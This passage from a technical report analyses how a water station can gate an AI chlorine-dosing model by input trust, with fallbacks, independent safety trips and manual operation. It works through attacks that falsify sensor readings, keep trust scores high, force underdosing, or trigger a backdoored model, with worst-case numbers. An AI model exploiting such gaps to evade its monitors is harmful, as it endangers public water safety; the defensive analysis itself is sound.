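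The copies agree because model confidence assumes that the inputs are true. A dose based on false readings can be right only by luck. Leaving luck aside, and treating both estimates as probabilities:

chance that the dose is right = model confidence × input trust

With a model confidence of 0.95 and an input trust of 0.30, the chance is 0.285. A perfect model would raise it only to 0.30.

The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses "silent failure" for a system that acts confidently on a wrong picture of the world. In its example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If something blocks its view and only 0.8 metres of clearance is certain, the robot shouldn't continue, however confident its planner is. A motion controller that relies on an outdated map would let it continue.

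Or's remedy is to test an action against every state that the evidence allows. Suppose the dosing model proposes 1.4 mg/L, and at least 0.5 mg/L must remain in the water. If the readings put the water's consumption at 0.7 to 0.9 mg/L, at least 0.5 mg/L will remain and the dose passes. If doubtful readings widen that range to 0.4 to 1.2 mg/L, as little as 0.2 mg/L could remain, so the dose fails.

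### Calibration and conformal prediction

A confidence score is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its outputs are right about as often as the score implies. If the model gives 1,000 doses a confidence of 90 percent, about 900 should be right. If only 700 are, engineers can correct the scale so that the model's 90 percent becomes 70 percent. But this correction is based on past data, and Or warns that modern neural networks can be overconfident and sensitive to changes in their data.

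Conformal prediction goes further and gives a range with a guarantee. The usual version, split conformal prediction, would work like this at the station:

1. Engineers set aside 99 past cases that the model was not trained on and for which they later worked out the right dose.
2. They run the model on each case and record the size of its error.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which is, say, 0.15 mg/L.
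4. For each new dose, the software reports a range of 0.15 mg/L either side.

The right dose then falls within the range at least 90 percent of the time. With the new case there are 100 errors. If the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This works for any model, but a bad model gets a very wide range.

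*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a paper on language models, identifies exchangeability as the guarantee's only assumption, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases. If storms make up 2 percent of the year, the range could miss the right dose in every storm and still be correct 90 percent of the time overall.

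An attacker breaks the assumption by tampering with the readings in the new case, since the 99 old cases had untampered readings. When both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high, the model outputs a dose of 1.0 mg/L and the software reports a range of 0.85 to 1.15 mg/L. The right dose is 1.6 mg/L, so the error is 0.6 mg/L every time and the range is wrong in every attacked case. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) derives the same result for software that classifies network traffic. The chance that the range is correct equals the share of errors no larger than the old cut-off, and a strong enough attack can reduce that share to zero.

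Researchers have found partial remedies for this loss of coverage. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that calibrating on data they had attacked themselves could keep coverage near its target over a range of attack strengths. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced the loss on image data that had shifted by a limited amount, but their method gave larger prediction sets.

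To cover readings that are wrong by up to 0.6 mg/L at the station, the range would have to extend about 0.75 mg/L either side of the dose. It would then be 1.5 mg/L wide, the same width as the whole permitted range. Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to measure model confidence on unfamiliar but accurate data, but the gate needs a separate measure of input trust.

### Building the gate

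The gate runs inside the dosing control zone, on a different machine from the model. In each five-minute cycle it does the following:

1. It collects evidence about each input and gives the input a trust score from 0 to 1.
2. It combines the scores into one.
3. It converts the combined score into a share of authority, *a*, also from 0 to 1.
4. It uses *a* to calculate a dose between the fallback and the model's request, and passes the result to the command check.
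5. When trust recovers, it raises *a* slowly.

Trust in an analyser depends on its residual, the gap between its reading and the value predicted from the dose. Suppose trust falls linearly from 1 at no gap to 0 at a gap of 0.5 mg/L. Suppose also that cloudy water has arrived, the model requests 2.4 mg/L, and one analyser looks doubtful.

| Input | Evidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser A | 0.25 mg/L below the prediction | 0.50 |
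| Analyser B | 0.05 mg/L below the prediction | 0.90 |
| Flow meter | Close to the flow implied by the tank's rising level | 0.95 |
| Temperature meter | Matches a second thermometer | 1.00 |
| Turbidity meter | Close to this morning's laboratory result | 0.90 |

#### The lowest score or the average

The average of these scores is 0.85 and the lowest is 0.50. Averaging is risky because high scores can offset a low one. If analyser A had a trust score of 0 and the other four inputs had scores of 1, the average would still be 0.80, and the model would keep its full authority under the formula below.

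Taking the lowest score is safer when one false input is enough to cause a harmful dose. It also prevents high model confidence, which the gate can include as a sixth score, from making up for low input trust. Averaging is reasonable when several independent sensors measure the same thing and the model uses their median, so that one bad sensor has little effect.

Using the lowest input score causes more false alarms as the number of inputs grows. If each input's score independently drops too low in 1 percent of cycles, at least one of five does so in about 5 percent of cycles, and at least one of 50 in about 39 percent. An owner with 50 inputs could group the sensors that measure the same quantity, combine the scores within each group, and take the lowest group score.

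#### From trust to dose

The gate sets *a* to 0 when trust is 0.4 or less, and to 1 when trust is 0.8 or more. In between, *a* rises in a straight line:

*a* = (trust − 0.4) ÷ 0.4

applied dose = fallback + *a* × (AI dose − fallback)

At a trust of 0.5, *a* is 0.25. The model outputs a dose of 2.4 mg/L and the fallback is 1.6 mg/L, so the applied dose is 1.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.8 mg/L.

| Trust | Authority *a* | Applied dose (mg/L) |
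|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 2.4 |

The command check's limit of 0.3 mg/L per cycle could stop this design from working. If trust suddenly collapses while the station is dosing 2.4 mg/L, the gate's new dose of 1.6 mg/L is a change of 0.8 mg/L. The check would reject it and keep the last accepted dose, 2.4 mg/L, which is the one in doubt. Either the gate should move to the new dose in steps of at most 0.3 mg/L, which takes three cycles here, or the check should exempt moves towards the fallback.

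The model also needs the applied dose. If its calculation uses 2.4 mg/L when the station applied 1.8, the measured chlorine will be lower than predicted, and the model may request even more. The one-way gateway to the model's server would have to carry the applied dose as a sixth value.

#### Restoring authority slowly

Authority should fall at once but return gradually. If *a* can rise by at most 0.05 per cycle, the model needs 20 cycles, or 100 minutes, to go from no authority to full authority. Without this limit, a sensor that keeps moving in and out of its normal range would swing the dose back and forth. The water takes 30 minutes to reach the analysers, so the gradual return also gives staff time to see the effect of the first small changes. After a complete loss of trust, an operator should confirm the readings with a hand sample before *a* rises.

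### Blending and three alternatives

Instead of blending the two doses, the gate could reduce the model's authority by narrowing its permitted range, requiring an operator's approval or disconnecting the model. At *a* = 0.25, the narrower range could extend a quarter of the way from the fallback dose to each normal limit, which gives 1.45 to 1.825 mg/L.

| Method | Result of a request for 2.4 mg/L | Result of a request for 1.7 mg/L |
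|---|---|---|
| Blending | 1.8 | 1.625 |
| Narrower limits, with larger requests trimmed | 1.825 | 1.7 |
| Operator approval | 1.6 until somebody approves | 1.6 until somebody approves |
| Full disconnection | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Blending and narrower limits have the same worst case, since a request for the maximum of 2.5 mg/L produces 1.825 mg/L with either method. Blending avoids a sudden stop at the limit, but narrower limits leave small corrections intact and are easier for engineers to test, so they are probably the better choice for a single setpoint.

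Approval helps only if the operator has information that the model lacks. An operator looking at the same two false analysers will probably approve the same bad dose. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. For AI that actively updates control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or state changes that trigger human involvement. At the station, the approval screen should show the trip sensor's reading and the latest hand sample.

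Disconnecting the model is right when the doubt is about its server or credentials, because an intruder on that server can request any dose, and blending would still apply a quarter of the change they request.

Blending has a precedent in *λ-confident control*, a method in *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025). It mixes a forecast of conditions with a standard assumption, weighted by confidence, and plans with the mixture. The proof that this always leaves a workable plan requires every mixture of two allowed conditions to be allowed too. A single chlorine dose has the same property, because any dose between two safe doses is also safe.

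Blending several setpoints at once may not produce a workable combination. Suppose the model calls for pump 1 at full speed and pump 2 off, and the fallback calls for the reverse. An even blend runs both pumps at half speed, which may be too slow to lift any water. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives the difficulty of formally certifying blended control as one reason to switch between controllers instead.

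### When falling back is worth the cost

Falling back needlessly can leave the water with too little chlorine. If the readings were true and the cloudy water needed 2.4 mg/L, the fallback dose of 1.6 would leave no chlorine in it, and the blended dose of 1.8 would leave only 0.2. The owner therefore has to decide how likely false readings must be before the gate stops using the model's dose.

Let *p* be the probability that the readings are false, *H* the harm that the fallback avoids if they are, and *C* the cost of falling back if they are true. Keeping the model has an expected cost of *pH*, and falling back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Falling back is better when:

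*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If the avoided harm is nine times the cost of a needless fallback, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, so the gate should fall back once the chance that the readings are false reaches 10 percent, even if they are probably true. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. The 30 percent reset threshold in the Stockholm example fits the same formula, with *C* = 3 and *H* = 10 − 3 = 7.

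*C* depends on the weather. On a clear day, a fixed dose of 1.6 mg/L wastes a little chlorine at worst. In a storm, that dose may be dangerously low, so the gate should require stronger evidence before it falls back, unless the fallback also responds to turbidity.

The rule also shows why a single alarm from a noisy detector is weak evidence. In the earlier example, only 0.85 percent of alarms came from attacks. If attacks were the only cause of false readings, *H* would have to be about 117 times *C* to justify falling back after one alarm. But *p* includes false readings from any cause, such as a fouled analyser, so its true value is higher than 0.85 percent.

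This rule always chooses one controller or the other, because it assumes that harm grows in proportion to the model's share of the dose. Chlorine errors probably don't work that way, since an error of 0.1 mg/L is harmless and one of 0.6 is not. If the harm instead grows with the square of the error, and the fallback is right whenever the readings are false, the expected harm is lowest at:

*a* = (1 − *p*)*C* ÷ ((1 − *p*)*C* + *pH*)

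When *H* is nine times *C*, the best *a* is 0.68 for a *p* of 5 percent, 0.50 for 10 percent and 0.21 for 30 percent. At 10 percent, where the first rule would switch over completely, the second gives each controller half of the authority.

Owners shouldn't treat a trust score as a probability until they have compared past scores with hand samples. If a trust score of 0.8 meant a 20 percent chance of false readings, the switching rule would allow full authority only if *H* were no more than four times *C*. After the comparison, owners can move the limits of 0.4 and 0.8 if necessary.

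*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks, changing the threshold at which a robot handed over to its fallback affected the results far more than changing the uncertainty measure did. The measures were useful only once the underlying model was reasonably competent.

### Setting rate limits to match the alarm

The gate can't respond until the evidence arrives. With a steady error of 0.05 mg/L in the readings, the cumulative-sum alarm sounds in the eleventh cycle, after about 55 minutes. An error that small would normally do little harm, but a model with a backdoor could treat it as a trigger and request the maximum dose. The damage then depends on how far the dose can move in eleven cycles:

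largest change before the alarm = rate limit × cycles until the alarm

If the dose can rise by 0.1 mg/L per cycle, it goes from 1.6 to 2.5 mg/L in nine cycles and reaches its maximum two cycles before the alarm. If it can rise by only 0.02 mg/L per cycle, it has risen by about 0.22 mg/L, to 1.82 mg/L, when the alarm sounds. If the dose is falling instead, the slower limit leaves it at 1.38 mg/L. On a day when the water uses up 0.8 mg/L, 0.58 mg/L remains, which is still above the minimum of 0.5 mg/L.

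An engineer who chooses a rate limit without considering the alarm delay can easily choose one that gives no protection. The limit should be no more than the largest change the water can tolerate, divided by the number of cycles the alarm takes. If the water can tolerate a change of 0.3 mg/L and the alarm takes eleven cycles, the limit must be no more than 0.027 mg/L per cycle.

The slower limit also delays the response to real storms. Raising the dose from 1.4 to 2.0 mg/L would take two and a half hours instead of 30 minutes. A faster alarm would help, and so would a limit that depends on independent evidence. For example, the gate could allow 0.1 mg/L per cycle while the trip's sensor agrees with the analysers, and 0.02 when that sensor is unavailable. The slow limit should apply only to moves away from the fallback, so that it never delays a return to safety.

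### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have long paired a capable controller they can't fully verify with a simple one they can. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, has a high-performance controller, a safe controller and a decision module that chooses between them. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module switches to the safe controller if the high-performance controller's action may be unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that the design was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems, and that others have since used it with deep learning.

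A gate that uses only the values *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 closely resembles Simplex, but the Simplex module checks whether an action is safe in the current state, while the gate checks whether the plant's data about that state are accurate. If both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high, a Simplex module that relies on them will treat 1.0 mg/L as safe. The station needs both checks, and the command check already performs most of the Simplex module's function.

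*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a factory design with the same gap. A conventional PID controller runs continuously alongside the main controller. It takes over without interrupting production if the main controller is unavailable, produces a setpoint outside its range or is overruled by an operator. Keeping the fallback running is good practice because it can take over at once. But if a false reading led to a setpoint within the range, the fallback would not take over unless an operator noticed and overruled the main controller.

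Simplex also needs real separation between its parts. *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes BlueBox, a version for vehicles that runs a formally verified safety controller on isolated hardware. The controller can veto commands that would flip a drone or take it out of its permitted area. The review also describes a design in which the backup controller receives the main controller's inputs after a delay, so if a harmful input disables the main controller, the backup can discard that input before using it.

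A fallback that calculated the dose from older readings could use this idea. The delay would have to be longer than the alarm takes to trigger, so if the alarm came in the eleventh cycle, the readings would have to be at least 55 minutes old. In a storm, readings that old could be almost as misleading as false ones.

### Attacks on the gate

#### Sensors that the gate and the model share

The gate fails if its evidence comes from the same source as the false readings. If an intruder makes every meter in the dosing zone report consistent false values, every trust score stays near 1 and the model keeps its full authority.

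*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex arrangement doesn't by itself make its parts independent. Engineers have to examine shared sensors, power, processors and communication, and show that the monitor detects danger early enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant learning-based systems can share the same faults, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor rather than duplicating the same equipment. At the station, the best independent evidence is still the trip's sensor.

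Using a second learned model to judge trust can recreate the problem. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "predictive safety illusion", in which a model used as a safety checker makes a confident but wrong prediction and so certifies a dangerous action. A simple formula that an engineer can check by hand is a better basis for the gate, if the process allows one.

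#### An attacker who keeps trust high

Even with an independent prediction, an attacker can keep the error in a false reading small enough that the model retains some authority. The owner can calculate the worst case, assuming that both analysers read too high, the fallback dose of 1.6 mg/L is right for the day, and the prediction behind the trust score has not been tampered with.

The dose can fall by no more than the error in the readings, because the model stops cutting it when the displayed chlorine returns to 0.8 mg/L. The gate also limits the fall to *a* × 0.6 mg/L, because the lowest permitted dose is 0.6 mg/L below the fallback.

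| Readings too high by (mg/L) | Trust | Authority *a* | Largest fall in dose (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 or more | 0.40 or less | 0 | 0 |

An attacker does the most harm with an error of 0.225 mg/L, which leaves about 0.58 mg/L in the water. A larger error does less harm because the gate reduces the model's authority faster than the error grows. Without the gate, an error of 0.6 mg/L would leave only 0.2 mg/L. An owner can use this calculation to compare gate settings before buying anything.

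A model can also get into trouble without its confidence dropping. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests of a chemistry robot, a cautious threshold helped by handing more of a delicate task to a slower, rule-based backup. But the learned controller sometimes reached a state from which the robot couldn't recover, and the controller's uncertainty never triggered the switch. These failures are another reason to use evidence from outside the model, and the researchers plan to add force sensors so that the backup takes over earlier.

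#### Forcing a fallback

An attacker may trigger the gate deliberately. Suppose a storm raises the water's chlorine use to 1.4 mg/L, and the model correctly sets the dose to 2.2 mg/L. The attacker makes one analyser's readings fluctuate until its trust score falls below 0.4. The gate then returns the dose to 1.6 mg/L, leaving only 0.2 mg/L of chlorine in the water. This is easier than deceiving the model, because the false readings don't need to be believable. Using the lowest trust score makes the attack easier still, because one bad sensor is enough to trigger the gate.

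The main defence is a fallback that stays safe in bad weather. Whenever the gate removes the model's authority, it should alert an operator to take a hand sample, and it should log repeated fallbacks as a possible attack. If other evidence shows that only one analyser is bad, the model could continue with the remaining one, provided engineers have tested it with a single analyser.

The trip protects the town only from an overdose, so the owner could also let the model set the dose above the fallback but not below it while trust is low. This would prevent the forced underdose in the storm, but an attacker could then push the dose up to 2.5 mg/L on an ordinary day and leave 1.7 mg/L in the water, about twice the usual amount. The water quality manager should decide whether that risk is acceptable.

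#### What experiments have tested

There is little evidence on how a complete gate performs under attack. Qian and Xing tested conformal prediction under attack, but a prediction range is only one part of a gate. The robot studies show more of the handover to a fallback. For example, *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV-UGV Cooperative Systems* (2026) describes a gate for a ground vehicle and a drone that work together. The gate estimates reliability from how large the target appears in the image and how steady the predicted heading is. When reliability is low, the gate uses a limited blend to change the command cautiously.

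Both signals come from the same camera images as the heading. A large, steady false target would presumably score well on both, just as two analysers giving steady false readings can appear healthy at the station. Good results with blurred or partly hidden targets would therefore be little evidence of how the signals respond to deliberate deception.

### What the frameworks require

The closest requirement to gating in IEC 62443 is SR 3.6, on deterministic output. Its counterpart for single products is CR 3.6 in Part 4-2. The US edition of that part (ISA, 2018) requires products connected to a process, at all four security levels, to be able to set their outputs to a predetermined state if they can't maintain normal operation. The options are to remove power from the output, hold the last good value, use a fixed value, or choose among these according to the current state.

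At the station, removing power would stop the pump and leave the water untreated. Holding the last good value could keep a dose that false readings had already shifted. The fixed value of 1.6 mg/L matches the gate's output at *a* = 0. A blended dose of 1.8 mg/L is not one of the listed options, so an owner shouldn't assume that a product certified for CR 3.6 can produce it.

A bigger gap is that these options apply only when normal operation cannot be maintained. When a model receives false readings, the model, the controller and the analysers' network link are all still operating normally, so a supplier could meet CR 3.6 in full with a product that never responds to false data. The 2026 draft amendment to Part 4-2, from a committee of the European standards body CENELEC, would limit the requirement to cases where an attack prevents normal operation. It also drops the option most like a gate,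 choosing the output according to the current state, from its list of examples.

The overlay in SP 800-82 (Stouffer et al.) gives owners more freedom to define the condition. It adds two controls from SP 800-53, CP-12 (safe mode) and SI-17 (fail-safe procedures), to the low-, moderate- and high-impact baselines. It also adds SC-24 (failing in a known state), which was already in the high-impact baseline, to the moderate one.

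| Provision | What it asks of the owner | Use at the station |
|---|---|---|
| CP-12, safe mode | Plan for conditions beyond the owner's control, to limit harm to safety and the environment | List low input trust as a condition for restricted operation |
| SC-24, fail in known state | Choose a failure state that suits the process | Choose continued dosing at 1.6 mg/L over a stopped pump |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Decide which failures need a response, and record the reasons | Record the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 and the values of *C* and *H* |
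| Joint guidance | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Hand over completely when trust is 0.4 or less |

Another control, SI-22 on information diversity, supports giving the gate independent evidence. NIST SP 800-82 gives sensor voting and state estimation as examples, but its overlay does not include SI-22 in any of its three baselines. An owner could therefore meet even the high baseline with a gate that relies entirely on the model's own sensors.

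None of these requirements and controls mentions confidence gating or a gradual reduction in authority. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners comes closest. They tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds. They also want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, and owners to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. They give no threshold values, and their example concerns the model's outputs, which can look normal when its inputs are false.

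Vehicle safety has a more direct precedent. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points to ISO 21448, which emphasises defining the conditions a system is designed for, detecting when it has left them and then triggering a safe fallback. A waterworks could specify its gate in the same way, with true readings as one of the conditions. An auditor could then test whether the gate falls back when an engineer falsifies an analyser's reading.

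## Fallback control, safety systems and recovery

A waterworks must keep chlorinating while engineers find out whether somebody has fed its model false data, so when the gate removes the model's authority, something else has to set the dose, possibly for weeks. The station's fallback so far has been a fixed dose of 1.6 mg/L, but the owner has other options, and the best one depends on what has failed. The station's numbers are again illustrative.

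### What can take over from the model

The owner could hold the last accepted dose, use a fixed table, hand over to a conventional controller, ask an operator to set the dose, or shut down.

The simplest table has one entry, 1.6 grams of chlorine per cubic metre of water, which the controller multiplies by the flow as usual. The calculation doesn't use chlorine readings, so an attacker can't change the dose by falsifying them. A longer table could give 1.6 grams per cubic metre for clear water and 2.2 for cloudy water.

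A conventional controller would adjust the dose until the analysers read 0.8 mg/L. With accurate analysers, this works better than a dosing table because it corrects for whatever the water uses up. But if both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high, the controller cuts the dose until they read 0.8 mg/L, just as the model did, and only 0.2 mg/L remains in the water. The table below shows how each option performs under this attack. In the first row, the model had already cut the dose to 1.0 mg/L before the switch.

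| Fallback | Chlorine left on a clear day (mg/L) | Chlorine left in a storm (mg/L) | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last accepted dose, 1.0 mg/L | 0.2 | None | A correct dose at the moment of the switch |
| Fixed dose, 1.6 mg/L | 0.8 | 0.2 | Flow meter |
| Table with a dose for cloudy water | 0.8 | 0.8 | Flow and turbidity meters |
| Conventional controller | 0.2 | 0.2 | Flow meter and analysers |
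| Operator with hand samples | About 0.8 | About 0.8 | A trained person on site |
| Stopping the chlorine pump | None | None | A working switch |

The two-dose table is the best automatic option here, but it can still be attacked. If an intruder freezes the turbidity meter at a clear-water value, the station doses 1.6 mg/L in the storm and leaves 0.2 mg/L. If the flow meter reads 400 m³/h when the true flow is 500 m³/h, the pump feeds 640 g/h, a real dose of only 1.28 mg/L.

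A fallback should therefore avoid whichever instruments are in doubt, and the owner may want more than one fallback. The conventional controller is suitable when the model server has crashed but the analysers still work. The table is suitable when the analysers are in doubt. If somebody may have altered the controller, an operator has to set the pump by hand.

A shutdown here has to stop the water as well as the chlorine. The town would then rely on its storage tank, which holds 3,000 m³ and would last six hours at most. In some chemical plants, by contrast, stopping the process is the safest choice.

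### Holding the last dose and switching without a jump

Holding the last accepted dose is sensible when the model misses a message or two, because the water rarely changes much in ten minutes. It fails if false readings began before the fallback, because the model will already have changed the dose in response. If the analysers started to read too high at 02:00 and a hand sample revealed the error at 03:00, the station could return to the dose from 01:55, but only if someone knew when the attack began, which is hard to tell when an attack is gradual.

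A change of controller can also jolt the process. Engineers call a switch without a jump "bumpless transfer". Many conventional controllers add a response to the present error to an integral, which is a running total built up from past errors:

dose = *K* × (target − reading) + integral

Suppose the model's server crashes while the station is dosing 2.2 mg/L in cloudy water. The analysers are accurate and read 0.7 mg/L against a target of 0.8, and *K* is 1. If the integral is still 1.5 from a clear day, the controller's first dose is 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 mg/L, a sudden cut of 0.6. To avoid this, the software resets the integral to 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1 when the controller takes over. The first dose is then 2.2 mg/L, and the controller adjusts it from there.

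This method is wrong when the current dose is suspect, because it starts from a value the attacker may have chosen. In that case the station should move to the dose in the table, in steps if necessary. Moving from 1.0 to 1.6 mg/L takes two steps of 0.3 mg/L. A chlorine pump could probably make the change at once, but a distillation column might not tolerate a sudden change.

### Why the trip needs its own sensor, logic and access rights

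The safety trip has to work after the model, the fallback and the operator have all failed, so it can't depend on the same equipment. IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. Inst Tools describes a system under this standard as a separate and independent combination of sensors, logic solvers (the computers that decide when to act) and final elements (the valves or switches that carry out the action).

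Sharing one sensor between the trip and the model can remove most of the trip's protection. Suppose the dosing controls cause an overdose once in ten years, and the trip fails to stop one overdose in 100. If the failures are independent, the trip misses an overdose once in 1,000 years. But if the trip uses one of the model's analysers, and a fifth of all overdoses happen because that analyser reads too low, the trip will miss all of those and fail about once in 50 years.

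Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The first part of IEC 61511 included requirements for preventing such failures in its 2003 edition (IEC, 2003), and the current edition covers measures against them (IEC, 2016).

A shared sensor is even worse against an attacker, because an attacker chooses what to tamper with. In the earlier example with frozen analysers and no dose limit, the trip stopped the pump because its own sensor measured the rising chlorine. A trip connected to the frozen analysers would not have stopped it.

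The trip needs separate logic for the same reason. If the trip were a few lines in the dosing controller's program, anyone who rewrote that program could remove it. The trip should also cut the pump's power through its own relay, without relying on the controller to execute a stop command. Some suppliers now combine control and safety functions in one logic solver and separate them internally. A buyer should ask whether one engineering password can change both.

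Access rights should follow the same division, so the login that widens the model's dose range shouldn't also be able to raise the trip's limit of 4.0 mg/L. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that no AI or optimisation system should be able to change trip settings, modify shutdown logic, suppress safety functions or bypass independent safeguards. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, reasons that process safety assumes every operator, sensor and controller can be wrong, so the system that optimises the plant shouldn't also protect it.

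Even an independent trip covers only the hazards its designers chose, which here are overdoses. To guard against underdoses, the owner could add a second function that stops water from entering the storage tank if the trip's sensor reads below 0.3 mg/L for ten minutes. That would catch the attack that leaves 0.2 mg/L, but a false alarm would start the tank's six-hour clock.

#### Language models and safety decisions

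CISA and its partners advise that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions, because they doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They warn that it can "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false information.

The boundary is hard to maintain when operators act on an assistant's advice. For example, the trip might stop the pump, and an assistant built on a language model might attribute the stop to a faulty sensor. An operator who resets the trip on that advice formally makes the decision but relies on the assistant's judgement. A written rule requiring a hand sample before any reset would ensure that the decision also depends on a measurement.

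### What human approval can and can't do

CISA and its partners want operators and engineers involved in decisions when AI affects control, especially critical decisions. When a model only advises, they suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. They expect people to supply context, catch the model's errors and stay in practice for emergencies. Staff should learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and know what to do when an output is wrong.

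This is good advice for decisions that can wait, but many of the station's decisions are urgent. Checking 288 proposed doses a day at three minutes each would take an operator 14.4 hours.

An emergency leaves even less time. Thapa and colleagues argue that the relevant delay runs from the start of an incident to its containment, including the time to validate, interpret and escalate the alert and approve a response. At the station, an operator might need 2 minutes to notice an alarm, 10 to take a hand sample, 5 to reach the water quality manager and 1 to switch controllers. During those 18 minutes, 150 m³ of badly dosed water would leave the works.

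The owner should therefore let the station fall back without approval and require approval only to restore the model's authority. A person can then investigate without the dose getting worse.

Overreliance is harder to fix. Thapa and colleagues describe automation bias, in which operators trust automated outputs too much and fail to intervene when they are wrong. Their literature review doesn't measure how often control-room operators approve bad proposals, but the station's conditions seem likely to encourage this bias. If one proposal a year is harmful, an operator also sees 105,119 harmless ones that year. The explanations that CISA and its partners recommend may not help. If the model cuts the dose because both analysers falsely read high, its explanation could accurately cite those readings without revealing that they are false.

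Operators catch some dangerous changes. In 2021, an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump to more than 100 times its normal value and changed it back. Officials treated this as an attack, though later accounts said it may have been an employee's mistake. The change was sudden and obviously wrong. A fall from 1.6 to 1.0 mg/L over half an hour, with normal readings on the screen, would be much harder to notice.

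### How long plants could run by hand

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The OT Cyber Coalition cited a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. In November, the coalition argued in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that operational resilience should be a central aim of US AI security policy.

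The figure comes from the annual industrial security survey that SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training organisation, presented on 10 November. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 696 practitioners took part. SANS asked whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without centralised control, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen percent considered themselves fully capable, 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent didn't know. The survey therefore doesn't show that 85 percent of plants would fail. The 40 percent is arguably more worrying, since a plant whose staff don't know has probably never tried.

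The question also describes a bigger loss than that of an AI supervisor. The controller still adjusts the pump to the flow if the dosing station loses only its model, but somebody has to do this by hand if the controller is lost too. If the flow rises from 500 to 600 m³/h at night and nobody changes the feed of 800 g/h, the dose falls to 1.33 mg/L and leaves a residual of 0.53 mg/L. Watching the flow for 48 hours would take four 12-hour shifts, and the waterworks has three technical staff.

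Forty-eight hours may also be too short. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 31 percent of the ransomware incidents in the survey kept a facility or system down for 8 to 30 days.

SANS surveyed senior security executives separately, and every one who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. Hinton points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS doesn't give the number of executives. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The answers about manual operation are all self-assessments.

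An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56 percent of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for running their control systems manually or at reduced capacity during an incident. The drop from 56 to 15 percent doesn't show a decline, because having a plan is much easier than lasting 48 hours.

Regular testing of resilience plans is uncommon, and drills often leave out the people who would carry out the response. Only 29 percent of respondents test their plans at least once a year, and 16 percent have never formally tested them. According to the executives, 83 percent of incident drills require the office IT security team, but only 58 percent require plant managers and frontline operators. Among practitioners, 68 percent said that losing one or two key people would delay a response or put it at severe risk.

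SecurityWeek reported that, in the 2024 survey, organisations that tested more often were more confident in running by hand. Confidence could rise without skill, so the station's owner should measure how far the chlorine strays from 0.8 mg/L during practice and how long the staff can keep going. Staff could switch the model off for one shift a month and dose from the table and hand samples, with each operator taking a turn. Once a year, they could practise without the controller as well.

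### Returning the model to service

Recovery can be slow even after quick detection. Hoffman notes that organisations in the 2025 SANS survey detected nearly half of their incidents within 24 hours but took more than a month to remediate almost a fifth of them. The fallback therefore has to work well enough through a month of changing weather that staff have no reason to rush the model back into service.

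CISA and its partners tell owners to add malicious activity against an AI system, and the system's failure, to their incident response plans. Thapa and colleagues want those plans to cover the model, its data, its outputs and its permissions, with procedures for quarantine, preserving evidence and manual operation. At the station, the sequence could be:

1. Isolate the model. The operator switches to the table, and a technician revokes the model's certificate and closes the conduits to its server. Island mode for the whole site is necessary only if the intruder may have gone further. The server stays on, because its memory may hold evidence.
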